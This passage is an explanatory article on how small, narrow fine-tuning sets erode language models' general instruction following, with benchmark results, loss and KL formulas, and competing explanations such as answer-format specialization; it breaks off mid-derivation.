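# How small, narrow fine-tuning sets change a language model's general instruction following

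## Fine-tuning, instruction following and how their loss is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. People use it to teach a finished chat model something specific, such as a body of facts, a labeling task or a house style. The training set is often small, from tens of examples to about ten thousand, and the examples tend to be similar. Training on them can make the model better at the task they cover but worse at following other instructions.

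In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, on short answers to questions about recent biomedical articles. The questions covered genetics, immunology, neuroscience, cancer and infection research. When asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote, the model wrote 155 words without a capital before fine-tuning. Afterwards, its whole reply to the same request was "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which is not a letter and begins with a capital.

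### From raw text to a narrow task

Such a model goes through three kinds of training. Pretraining adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Hugging Face pretrained SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics (*SmolLM3*, 2025). A pretrained model continues the text it is given, even when that text is an instruction. If asked for a letter, it may well add more requests for letters, because web pages contain lists of writing exercises. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the unhelpfulness of such models to this difference between predicting a web page and doing what a user wants.

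Instruction tuning closes much of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, collected demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. They then trained it further on human rankings of its outputs. Their raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. SmolLM3's developers used a much larger set, 1.8 billion tokens, and trained on it four times. The model produced by this stage is the initial model, against which any later damage is measured.

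Narrow fine-tuning starts from there. Shi and colleagues used 9,600 biomedical question–answer pairs and went through them once. One question asks how a nanoparticle form of the drug simvastatin changed the volume of stroke damage, compared with the plain drug. The answers total about 207,000 tokens, or some 22 per answer, far fewer than the 1.8 billion tokens before them. Such a set is unusual because its examples all have the same task, not because it is small. The demonstrations used in GPT-3's instruction tuning covered only a few thousand more prompts, but their tasks included writing stories, summarizing, brainstorming, rewriting and chat.

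### What the training loss contains and what it leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt x with a given answer y and makes that answer more probable. The quantity it drives down, the training loss, is the negative log probability of the answer, token by token:

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token of every answer in the set, and p is the probability that the model gives to a token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the surprising parts of an answer weigh most. (Shi and colleagues average over the tokens of each answer first, which keeps long answers from outweighing short ones.)

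The formula has no term for the voting letter, or for any other prompt outside the set. If a model kept its answers in a table with one row per prompt, biomedical training would leave the row for letters exactly as it was. A neural network has no such rows. The same weights produce every answer, and whatever happens to the letter happens through them. Take one small step of size η, by plain gradient descent, on a single training example (x, y). To first order, the log probability of some other answer z to some other prompt x′ changes by

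η · ∇log p(z | x′) · ∇log p(y | x)

Here ∇ is the gradient, which lists how much a log probability changes as each weight changes. The formula multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the two answers depend on the weights in unrelated ways, the sum is near zero and the probability of z stays about the same. If they depend on the weights in similar ways, z becomes more likely even though nobody trained the model on it. Much of the dispute over forgetting is about which answers depend on the weights in similar ways, and why.

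Researchers measure how far a model has moved with the KL divergence, a number that says how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(v) log (p₀(v) / p(v))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes v. Suppose the initial model p₀ answers some request with a single sentence half the time and at length half the time, while the fine-tuned model p gives a single sentence 99% of the time. Then KL(p₀ ‖ p) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01), which is about 1.61 with natural logarithms. Identical distributions would give 0. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(p ‖ p₀) is only about 0.64 here. The first direction, called forward KL when p₀ is the reference, is large when the new model almost never does something the reference often does. The reverse direction increases less in that case and more when the new model does things the reference almost never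 does.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) write the SFT loss as the forward KL divergence from the source of the answers to the model, plus a constant that does not depend on the model's weights. SFT therefore pulls the model toward that source on the prompts in the set. A trainer can also add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its initial version on chosen prompts. Shi and colleagues point out that this penalty, like the SFT loss, affects all other prompts only through the shared weights, which makes the choice of prompts important.

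Training text is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if a person or another model did. Chen and colleagues compare three sources of answers. The first is a model with 70 billion weights, whose answers are off-policy for the smaller models that learn from them. The second is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The current model writes new answers throughout training, so the data stay on-policy. The third source falls between these two and consists of answers that the initial model wrote once, before training began. They are on-policy only at the first step, because each update moves the model further from the one that wrote them. Off-policy training is not unusual, and part of SmolLM3's own instruction tuning used text from another model, Qwen3-32B.

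It is also possible to train far fewer weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns an addition to it. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x now produces

W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the initial model. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, while LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256. This saves a lot of memory, but training fewer weights doesn't necessarily protect against forgetting, because every input still passes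 through BA, including a request for a letter.

### Tests of instruction following

Instructions such as "be funny" are hard to score because judging the reply is a matter of taste. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing only instructions that a program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction, such as replying only in lowercase letters or using no commas. Under the strict score for whole prompts, a reply passes only if it obeys every checkable instruction in the prompt. A looser score first strips formatting asterisks or the opening and closing lines, so a reply doesn't fail because of an introduction like "Sure, here it is:", but some replies that broke the rule also pass.

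IFEval takes few resources to run, gives repeatable results, and is the most important test for this subject. It measures format compliance, the part of instruction following that concerns the form of an answer, along with a few checks on content such as required keywords. It can therefore miss damage that any user would notice at once. If the fine-tuned SmolLM3 had begun its sentence with a lowercase p, it would have passed a check for lowercase whether or not it had written a letter. A one-line reply also easily satisfies a ban on commas or an upper limit on words. Later benchmarks such as IFBench and ComplexBench use more varied and complex constraints, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026).

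IFEval is a generative test, in which the model writes a reply and is scored on it. A likelihood test presents a question with fixed options and counts the answer as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, so the model doesn't write anything. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is often run this way. Shi and colleagues put five solved questions before each new one and supply the opening words of the answer, so the model only has to choose an option. A model that no longer writes more than a sentence can still do well on that.

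Generative tests have the opposite weakness, because they can mark a correct answer wrong when it takes an unexpected form. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a program looks for the final answer in the model's text and gives no credit if it can't find it. A fall in the score may therefore mean that the model can no longer solve the problems, or only that it no longer presents its answers in the form the program expects. If the generative score falls and the likelihood score doesn't, the second explanation becomes more likely, but it isn't proved, because picking an option and working out a solution are different tasks.

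### Gain and forgetting as numbers

Write a₀ for the accuracy of the initial model on some test and a for its accuracy after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues define the gain on the target task T, the task that the narrow set is meant to teach, and the average drop over M other tests T₁ to T_M, as

gain = a(T) − a₀(T)

drop = (1/M) · Σ (a₀(Tⱼ) − a(Tⱼ))

On the biomedical questions, SmolLM3 went from 83 confirmed answers out of 512 to 190, a gain of 20.9 percentage points. People usually use "forgetting" to mean the drop in instruction following, whatever its cause.

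Other definitions of forgetting give different numbers for the same model. Shi and colleagues replace each term of the drop with max(0, a₀ − a), so that an improvement on one test can't offset a loss on another. If one score falls by 20 points and a second rises by 10, forgetting is 5 points by the first formula and 10 by theirs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, divide each fall by the initial score and average over the stages of a longer course of training. By that measure, a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%, and a fall from 30% to 20% as 33%.

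A model's score before fine-tuning can also distort comparisons. Luo and colleagues found that forgetting tended to grow with model size between 1 and 7 billion weights, and suggested that the larger models had more performance to lose. Their MMLU scores support this, since the smallest model in one family began at about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### An old problem and four explanations

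The term "catastrophic forgetting" comes from research on much smaller networks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that made the problem known. They taught a network 17 sums that involve adding one, then 17 that involve adding two. Within five trials on the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%, and by 15 trials there were none. The forgetting is called "catastrophic" because humans forget gradually. French attributes it to the single set of shared weights, which also lets networks generalize. The review also reports that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, though not always. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) addressed the problem in modern deep networks. In language models, Ouyang and colleagues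 saw scores on several public tests fall during the reinforcement learning stage and called this an "alignment tax". Luo and colleagues then found forgetting across several model families.

There are four competing explanations for how narrow fine-tuning changes general instruction following, and more than one may be true. The first is that the model learns the form of the narrow answers, such as their brevity, and applies it to every request. The second is that new training overwrites weights that earlier abilities depended on. The third is that training on off-policy text shifts the model toward answers it would not have written itself. The fourth is that the model infers from the examples what sort of assistant would answer that way, then behaves like that assistant everywhere. This last explanation matters most for emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples makes a model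 broadly harmful or hostile.

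## What changes after a few thousand narrow examples

Shi and colleagues give the most detailed record of what models keep and lose after fine-tuning on sets of this size, and an explanation of forgetting has to fit both. They fine-tuned the small chat models SmolLM3, Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. They trained each one twice, each time starting from the original model, once on 9,600 short question–answer pairs about biomedicine and once on 9,600 about energy and engineering. All six resulting models got better at answering reworded questions about the facts they had trained on, by 15 percentage points on average.

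### Tests that need a written answer

The table below shows how the same six models performed on general tests. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems. HumanEval+ contains short programming tasks, and a program checks each answer by running the code.

| Test | Average change (points) | Range over the six models | Median words per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190, 20 |
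| BIG-Bench Hard | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122, 54 |
| HumanEval+ | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46, 23 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242, 42 |
| MMLU (likelihood test) | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | no written answer |

Scores on the four generative tests fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU scores hardly changed. A few scores fell to zero or close to it. After the biomedical training, SmolLM3 went from solving about half of the 64 programming tasks to solving none. Phi-4-mini's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 74% to 4%.

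Shi and colleagues used only part of each test, including 120 of the 541 IFEval prompts, and ran plain fine-tuning once per model and subject. Chance can't explain a fall of 45 points on 120 prompts, but it could hide a loss of two or three points on the 285 MMLU questions. We can therefore conclude only that MMLU scores hardly moved, not that they stayed the same.

Another experiment of similar size suggests that this kind of training can damage knowledge as well as the writing of answers. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about 200 invented authors, training on 90% of a set of 4,000 question–answer pairs, 20 per author. A version of Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points on MMLU and 9.4 on IFEval, the reverse of the pattern in Shi and colleagues' results. Meta's Llama-3-8B lost 3.6 points on MMLU and 21.7 on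 IFEval. The two models learned the facts about equally well, going from roughly 53% to 83% on multiple-choice questions about the invented authors.

Prashant and colleagues trained on their examples for up to five passes and chose the learning rate that gave the best score on the new facts, whereas Shi and colleagues made one pass at a fixed rate. Either difference might explain why MMLU fell in one case and held in the other. The stable score comes from particular training runs and doesn't show that narrow fine-tuning generally leaves MMLU unchanged.

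Prashant and colleagues also tested the reliability of their Qwen3-4B in three ways. Its accuracy fell by 13.9 points on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers based on common misconceptions. It fell by 9.8 points on HaluEval, where the model must identify which of two answers contains made-up information. The model's stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. None of these tests requires a long reply, so a habit of answering briefly can't fully explain these declines.

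### Shorter answers and broken formats

Shorter answers are still the most visible change in Shi and colleagues' models. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the initial models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After fine-tuning, the models gave much shorter answers even to requests unrelated to biomedicine or engineering.

A very short reply breaks some instructions automatically, such as a minimum number of words. That accounts for little of the fall on IFEval. The pass rate on limits of length went from 59% to 48%, one of the smallest declines. These fell much further:

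- instructions to begin or end with a given phrase, from 90% to 13%
- required content such as a postscript or placeholders, from 100% to 24%
- combined demands such as giving two separate answers, from 73% to 10%
- formats such as sections, lists or JSON, from 90% to 35%

Compliance fell from 82% to 51% for keyword rules, from 84% to 64% for letter-case rules, and only from 90% to 81% for punctuation rules, which short replies easily satisfy. It fell from 100% to 33% for instructions to reply in a particular language, but each model was tested on only five of these. Several other categories are also small, with 12 to 16 instructions each.

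On BIG-Bench Hard, part of the loss comes from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. Their share rose from 6% to 45%, even though every prompt included three worked examples of the expected format. These answers probably don't explain the whole decline, even though their increase across the six models (625) exceeded the drop in correct answers (583). Accuracy among the answers that the program could parse also fell, from 76% to 64%. Those answers may have come from an unusual selection of questions, so this isn't a clean measure of reasoning, but it suggests that the models also got worse at the problems or stopped working through them.

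Shi and colleagues then compared answer length with accuracy across 60 fine-tuned models, which covered the same three initial models and two subjects with ten training methods, several of which aim to reduce forgetting. They ranked the models by answer length relative to the initial model and by change in accuracy. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical, was highest on BIG-Bench Hard at 0.84, followed by MATH-500 at 0.81 and IFEval at 0.77.

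These correlations are strong, but they don't show that short answers cause the failures. A training method that changes a model less would preserve both its answer length and its accuracy, even if neither affected the other. The individual answers provide better evidence. Shi and colleagues took the questions that the initial model had answered correctly and sorted the new answers by length. Under plain fine-tuning on BIG-Bench Hard, answers less than a quarter as long as the original were wrong or unreadable 95% of the time, compared with 27% for answers within about 25% of the original length. Answers much longer than the original also failed often, both in the plain models and across all 60.

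The biomedical answers averaged about 22 tokens and the engineering answers about 37, so if shorter examples do more harm, the biomedical set should be worse. By Shi and colleagues' average over all five tests, it was worse for SmolLM3 (43 points lost against 25) and Phi-4-mini (37 against 24), but Qwen3-4B lost about 20 points with either set. On IFEval alone, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini each lost 10 points less after the biomedical training than after the engineering training. These results don't fit a simple rule that shorter examples do more damage, but they are weak evidence against it because the sets also differ in subject.

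### Instructions that the training never put to use

Narrow training can also make a model ignore explicit instructions in the prompt. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to estimate the carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy in a described meal. Training reduced the average error on English descriptions from 35.3 to 16.4. But when given "Hello, world!" as the meal description, a fine-tuned model gave it a carbohydrate value, whereas the same model before fine-tuning had identified the text as unrelated to food.

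To test this on a larger scale, Tang and colleagues put IFEval prompts where the meal description belongs. The three models recognized 98.8% of these prompts as unrelated to food before fine-tuning and 22.6% afterwards. Qwen3-8B fell the most, from 99.6% to 10.7%. Tang and colleagues also tested meal descriptions in other languages, and the share of replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9% after fine-tuning.

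These results are more surprising given the prompt, which Tang and colleagues used in both training and testing. It includes instructions to identify unrelated input as irrelevant and set all four numbers to zero, and to write the explanation in the language of the description. Every training example described a meal in English, so neither instruction affected the right answer, and the model could ignore both without raising its training loss. This fits the results, but Tang and colleagues didn't test whether it caused them, for instance by adding a few non-food examples to the training set.

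The models' average error on non-English meals fell from 85.6 to 59.6, so they had not simply lost their other languages. They got better at estimating the contents of a meal described in French, for example, but almost always explained the estimate in English. Any explanation of forgetting has to account for the new skill carrying over to other languages while the models stopped following the instruction about which language to reply in.

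These figures don't show what a few thousand examples would have done, because the training set was much larger than the others. The models were trained on each of 40,000 meal descriptions ten times, for a total of 400,000 presentations, compared with 9,600 in each of Shi and colleagues' runs.

The scoring is also crude. Tang and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it contained "contribute about" or "contributes about", because these words indicate an invented estimate in one test and an English reply in the other. The prompt recommends this phrasing for describing meals. A model that invented a meal but worded the estimate differently, or replied in English without the phrase, would pass. If the initial models varied their wording more, the check would have missed more of their failures, and the drop would look larger than it was. This seems very unlikely to explain a drop from 77%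 to 2%, though.

Finally, Tang and colleagues put "Hello, world!" inside a request for a nutrition estimate. They report no test of whether the models answer an ordinary greeting with carbohydrate values, or of how the models do on IFEval outside the nutrition prompt. They measured a failure to follow the exceptions to a task, which is narrower than a failure to follow instructions in general.

### Reasoning and coding models

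The nutrition models are three of the 19 fine-tuned models that Tang and colleagues compared with their initial versions. The other 16 are public models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which various developers had trained on mathematical reasoning or coding. Tang and colleagues don't give the sizes of these training sets, so the losses can't be related to the number of examples. These sets belong in a separate group from the small sets of short answers, and are useful mainly because their examples are so different.

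Tang and colleagues report that general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points across all 19 models. Without the two nutrition measures, the average fall across the other nine is 23.7 points. IFEval scores fell from 71.3% to 52.7% in the mathematics models and from 75.0% to 45.1% in the coding models. The coding models also fell from 95.9% to 62.2% on CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation about a passage. They fell less on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about actions and plans, from 77.0% to 65.9%.

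Developers had trained most of these models on long written-out reasoning, and the models produced long reasoning in response. The coding models generated an average of about 10,800 tokens per question on SQuAD 2.0, where the right answer is a short excerpt from a given passage or a statement that the passage doesn't contain the answer. On IFEval, the mathematics models averaged about 7,500 tokens and the coding models about 10,800. Instruction following can therefore get worse while answers get longer, so learning to be brief can't be a general description of the damage. Learning to match the length of the training examples would fit both cases.

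In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, using only lowercase letters. The initial model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote in lowercase but made an arithmetic mistake and got −8x + 3. The fine-tuned model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but broke the lowercase rule by starting its sentences with capitals and calling the remainder R(x).

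This problem comes from MathIF, a benchmark that adds such rules to mathematics questions. On MathIF as a whole, correct answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0% after the training, while replies that obeyed every rule fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. The share that did both fell from 21.1% to 15.1%. When Tang and colleagues asked for a program with exactly three lines of comments, however, the share of replies with both a correct program and the right number of comments rose from 6.4% to 15.2%. The models followed the comment rule less often than before, but their programming improved enough to raise the combined result.

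### Steadier answers on the trained task

How well a small model does a task often depends on how the instruction is phrased. Narrow training on the task can reduce this dependence, as Choi found in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026). Choi trained Qwen3 models to label 10,000 pairs of a search query and a passage as "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", using the same instruction each time. Choi then tested the models with ten other wordings of that instruction and scored how well they ranked passages on a scale from 0 to 1.

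Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored between 0.20 and 0.48, depending on the wording. After training with a short instruction, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55, with its worst score slightly better than its previous best. The standard deviation of the ten scores, which Choi uses to measure sensitivity, fell by 67% to 71% in this model and by 54% to 57% in the 4-billion-parameter model, depending on which of two instructions Choi used in training.

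The 8-billion-parameter model was already steady, and fine-tuning didn't change its sensitivity by a statistically reliable amount. In all three training runs, training with a short instruction left it steadier than training with an instruction that defined relevance in detail. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but inconclusive difference, and Mistral-7B showed none.

Choi's results are compatible with the losses found elsewhere, because all ten wordings ask for the same two labels. A model could respond more consistently to them by understanding the task better, or by giving less weight to the instruction and doing the trained task regardless. The second would cause harm only when someone asked for something else. The nutrition models show what that harm might look like, but Choi did not test the relevance models on any other kind of request, so it isn't known whether they have the same problem.

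### Cases with little or no loss

Even within Shi and colleagues' six runs, the damage varied by model and by benchmark. Qwen3-4B lost only 5 and 6 points on MATH-500, which could be chance on 100 problems, while the other two models lost between 35 and 45. In the same two runs, Qwen3-4B lost 43 and 33 points on IFEval, and its HumanEval+ score fell by about half after one and by three quarters after the other. Phi-4-mini showed the opposite pattern after the engineering training, losing 36 points on MATH-500 but only 6 on HumanEval+, which amounts to four programs. Two models can therefore lose different abilities after training on the same examples.

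Prashant and colleagues found small declines on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, where Qwen3-4B lost 2.0 points and Llama-3-8B lost 0.3. They then trained Qwen3-4B again on the same invented authors, with a learning rate that drops when the training loss is high. It learned the facts about as well as with ordinary training (83.3% against 83.5%), and its IFEval and MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Some of the decline under ordinary training therefore comes from the training method and is not necessary for learning the facts.

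Choi reports that after training on 20,000 examples of judging whether a product matched a search, Qwen3-8B wrote one of the two permitted labels about 99.8% of the time under all the wordings tested. It had done so before training as well. The examples taught this format, so the result does not show how well the model follows formats they did not contain.

Tang and colleagues also looked at 11 models that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. The models' average IFEval score went from 42.8% to 42.6%, and none lost more than 3.5 points. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, because the initial models had lower scores to begin with and so had less to lose. They had already been trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and scored just 37% or 59% on IFEval, depending on their size. The initial versions of the mathematics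 and coding models averaged above 70%.

### The cases side by side

The table gives scores before and after training where the studies report them, and the change in points where they don't. No model has more than 32 billion parameters, and the largest model in the rows that give a number of examples has about 8 billion.

| Model | Number and type of examples | What fell | What held or improved | Study |
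|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 9,600 short biomedical answers | IFEval 71% to 9%; BIG-Bench Hard 74% to 18%; HumanEval+ 52% to 0% | MMLU 59% to 58% | Shi and colleagues |
| Phi-4-mini | 9,600 short engineering answers | IFEval 68% to 23%; MATH-500 69% to 33% | MMLU 72% to 70%; HumanEval+ 56% to 50% | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 9,600 short engineering answers | IFEval 81% to 38%; HumanEval+ 59% to 31% | MMLU 72% to 73%; MATH-500 67% to 62% | Shi and colleagues |
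| Qwen3-4B | 3,600 answers about invented authors | MMLU −19.6; TruthfulQA −13.9; IFEval −9.4 | WinoGrande −2.0 | Prashant and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | The same 3,600, with a learning rate that adapts to the loss | TruthfulQA −2.6 | IFEval +0.5; MMLU −0.8 | Prashant and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 3,600 answers about invented authors | IFEval −21.7 | WinoGrande −0.3; MMLU −3.6 | Prashant and colleagues |
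| Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | 10,000 one-word relevance labels | No general tests | Ranking improved and varied less with wording | Choi |
| Qwen3-8B | 20,000 one-word product labels | No general tests | Valid labels stayed near 99.8% | Choi |
| Three nutrition models | 40,000 English meal descriptions, ten passes | Recognizing non-food input 98.8% to 22.6%; user's language 77.3% to 1.9% | Error on non-English meals improved | Tang and colleagues |
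| Eight mathematics models | Reasoning traces, sizes not given | IFEval 71.3% to 52.7% | Correct answers on MathIF rose from 40.6% to 65.0% | Tang and colleagues |
| Eight coding models | Coding tasks, sizes not given | IFEval 75.0% to 45.1%; CoQA 95.9% to 62.2% | Correct programs with three comment lines rose from 6.4% to 15.2% | Tang and colleagues |
| Eleven reasoning models | Reinforcement learning, sizes not given | No clear average loss | IFEval 42.8% to 42.6% | Tang and colleagues |

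## First view: the model learns the form of the answers and applies it everywhere

The questions in a narrow fine-tuning set differ, but the answers tend to look alike. They may all be one sentence long, all be in English, or all be one of two words. Learning this shared form lowers the loss on every example, whereas learning what one drug did in one trial lowers it on only one. The data also doesn't show where the form stops applying, so a model that answers every prompt in one sentence has the same training loss as a model that does so only for biomedical questions. On this view, most forgetting is the model applying the learned form to prompts where it doesn't belong.

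The incentive is easy to calculate for a task with two permitted answers, "True" and "False". If the right answer is "True", the loss splits exactly into two parts:

−log p(True | x) = −log P(label | x) − log P(True | x, label)

When a model is fine-tuned to answer with one of two permitted words, its loss has two parts. The first depends only on form, meaning whether the answer is one of the two words, and the second depends on choosing the right one. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives the two words a combined probability of 1%, split evenly. Its loss is then about 5.3, of which 4.6 comes from form and 0.7 from the choice. The model can remove 87% of this loss by learning to answer only with these two words, without learning anything about the task. By contrast, Zhang and Wu (2024) found in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* that models learn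 factual knowledge stably but slowly, and that it takes up significant model capacity.

### Trivia questions answered "True" or "False"

The experiment behind this view comes from *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022). Wang, Si and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion weights and no instruction tuning. They trained it on RTE, a set of 2,490 examples that each give a passage and a statement and ask whether the statement follows from the passage. The prompt ends with "Is it true or false?", and the answer is always one of those two words.

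During training, the model answered trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each prompt included one solved question to show what sort of answer to give. After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to requests for English-to-German translations were also "True" or "False". When asked to summarize an article about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, the fine-tuned model wrote "True". The original model wrote a summary, though it incorrectly named the British Grand Prix.

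This was a lot of training for such a small set. Each step used 64 examples, so by step 300 the model had gone through the data nearly eight times. By comparison, Shi and colleagues trained for one pass through their biomedical questions.

Wang and colleagues call the effect format specialization. By format they mean whatever the training answers share as text, including their language, length, style, punctuation and capitalization. The best evidence that format matters more than subject comes from comparing two of their training sets. They also trained the original model on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions whose answers are the letters A to D. The table gives scores on tests with one worked example in the prompt. CB and WiC are language tests whose answers are words such as "True" and "False". The other rows use various quality measures scored from 0 to 100, so scores are comparable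 only within a row.

| Test | Original mT5 | After True/False training | After A-to-D training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 0.0 |
| WiC (word meaning) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Web Questions | 9.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The True/False training lowered scores on every test except the two that also use True and False as answers, and it improved one of those considerably. The A-to-D training brought those two down to zero as well. A general loss of ability would not follow the answer format so closely.

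However, the original model was weak. It answered fewer than one in five trivia questions correctly, could barely translate, and had not been trained to follow instructions. The ability it lost, picking up a task from an example in the prompt, is related to instruction following in a chat model but not the same.

### What the model learns first

If learning the form is the quickest way to lower the loss, it should dominate the start of training. Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the RTE labels, so that "True" and "False" no longer depended on the passages and a model could learn only the form. They calculated the gradient on the shuffled examples and on the same examples with the correct labels, then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

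At the start of training, the similarity was close to 1, meaning that the correct labels pushed the weights in almost the same direction as random ones. The model was therefore learning almost nothing about entailment. After 400 steps the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and by then the model was answering nearly all the trivia questions with "True" or "False".

The high similarity at the start is strong evidence. The later similarity is harder to interpret, because shuffled labels no longer isolate the form once the model has learned some of the task. About half of the labels then contradict answers the model has learned to give, so the gradient also pushes the model to unlearn those answers. This would lower the similarity even if the model still had some form to learn. The count of "True" and "False" answers is better evidence that the model had already learned the form.

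### A remedy that stores the form in a removable prompt

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model learns the form first, something other than the model's own weights could absorb it. Their method, ProMoT, has two stages:

1. They put a "soft prompt" in front of every input. This is a series of 100 vectors that occupy the place of words but that training can adjust freely. They train only these vectors, for up to 5,000 steps, while the model stays fixed.
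2. They fix the soft prompt, leave it in front of every input, and train the model itself for up to 1,000 steps. Since the prompt already produces the right form, the remaining loss comes mostly from content.

To use the model for the trained task, they keep the soft prompt. For anything else they remove it.

With RTE as the training task, the method reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Without the soft prompt, the model scored 17.6 on TriviaQA, the same as before training, and 7.0 on XSum, slightly higher than before. It named the right race in the Grand Prix example. Its German translation score rose from 0.0 to only 2.0, which is about half the original score.

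The soft prompt helps only if it has learned the form before the model's weights start to change. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the TriviaQA score was 0.8. A soft prompt of random, fixed vectors did no better, and putting a worked example in ordinary words before each training input gave a score of 0.03.

After ordinary fine-tuning on English-to-French translation, the model tended to answer in French whatever the prompt asked for, so its score for translating into German fell from 4.0 to 0.7. With the two-stage method, the German score rose to 15.5 and the Romanian score rose from 1.8 to 18.5. The training had evidently taught the model something general about translation, but its habit of writing French hid the improvement. A model's score on a task can therefore fall after narrow training even when its ability at that task has improved.

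The two-stage method prevented only some of the damage. After the French training, the XSum score fell from 6.4 to 1.5 with the method and to 0.03 without it. Some of the form may have entered the model's weights in the second stage, since Wang and colleagues say the soft prompt isn't guaranteed to absorb all of it. Or the training may have harmed summarizing in a way unrelated to form. We can't determine from this experiment which explanation is right.

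### How one training step reaches another prompt

Training on entailment can change a model's answer to a trivia question because the same weights produce both answers. A step of gradient descent on a prompt x with answer y changes the weights by η ∇log p(y | x). For another prompt x′ with answer z, the dot product of this change and the gradient of log p(z | x′) gives the approximate change in log p(z | x′). The product of gradients, introduced earlier, is symmetric, so if training on a biomedical answer makes a one-line letter more likely, training on that letter would also make the biomedical answer more likely.

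Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this product into parts that are easier to interpret. A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If y and z are single tokens, the change is approximately

η · (e_z − p(x′))ᵀ K(x′, x) (e_y − p(x))

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to each token after the prompt x, and e_y is a list with a 1 for token y and zeros elsewhere. The factor on the right, e_y − p(x), is the model's error on the training example. It is large when the model gives the training token a low probability, and zero when that probability is 1. K(x′, x) is a table of how much a push on each token's score after x moves each token's score after x′. The factor on the left converts those movements into a change in the log probability of z.

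Now take the simplest possible table, in which a push on a token's score after x moves the same token's score after x′ by a fraction k of the push and affects no other token. Suppose that the model gives "True" and "False" the same small probability q on every entailment question, and train it on one example of each answer. The "True" example raises the score of "True" on a trivia question by ηk(1 − q) and lowers the score of "False" by ηkq. The "False" example does the reverse. Added together, both scores go up by

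ηk(1 − 2q)

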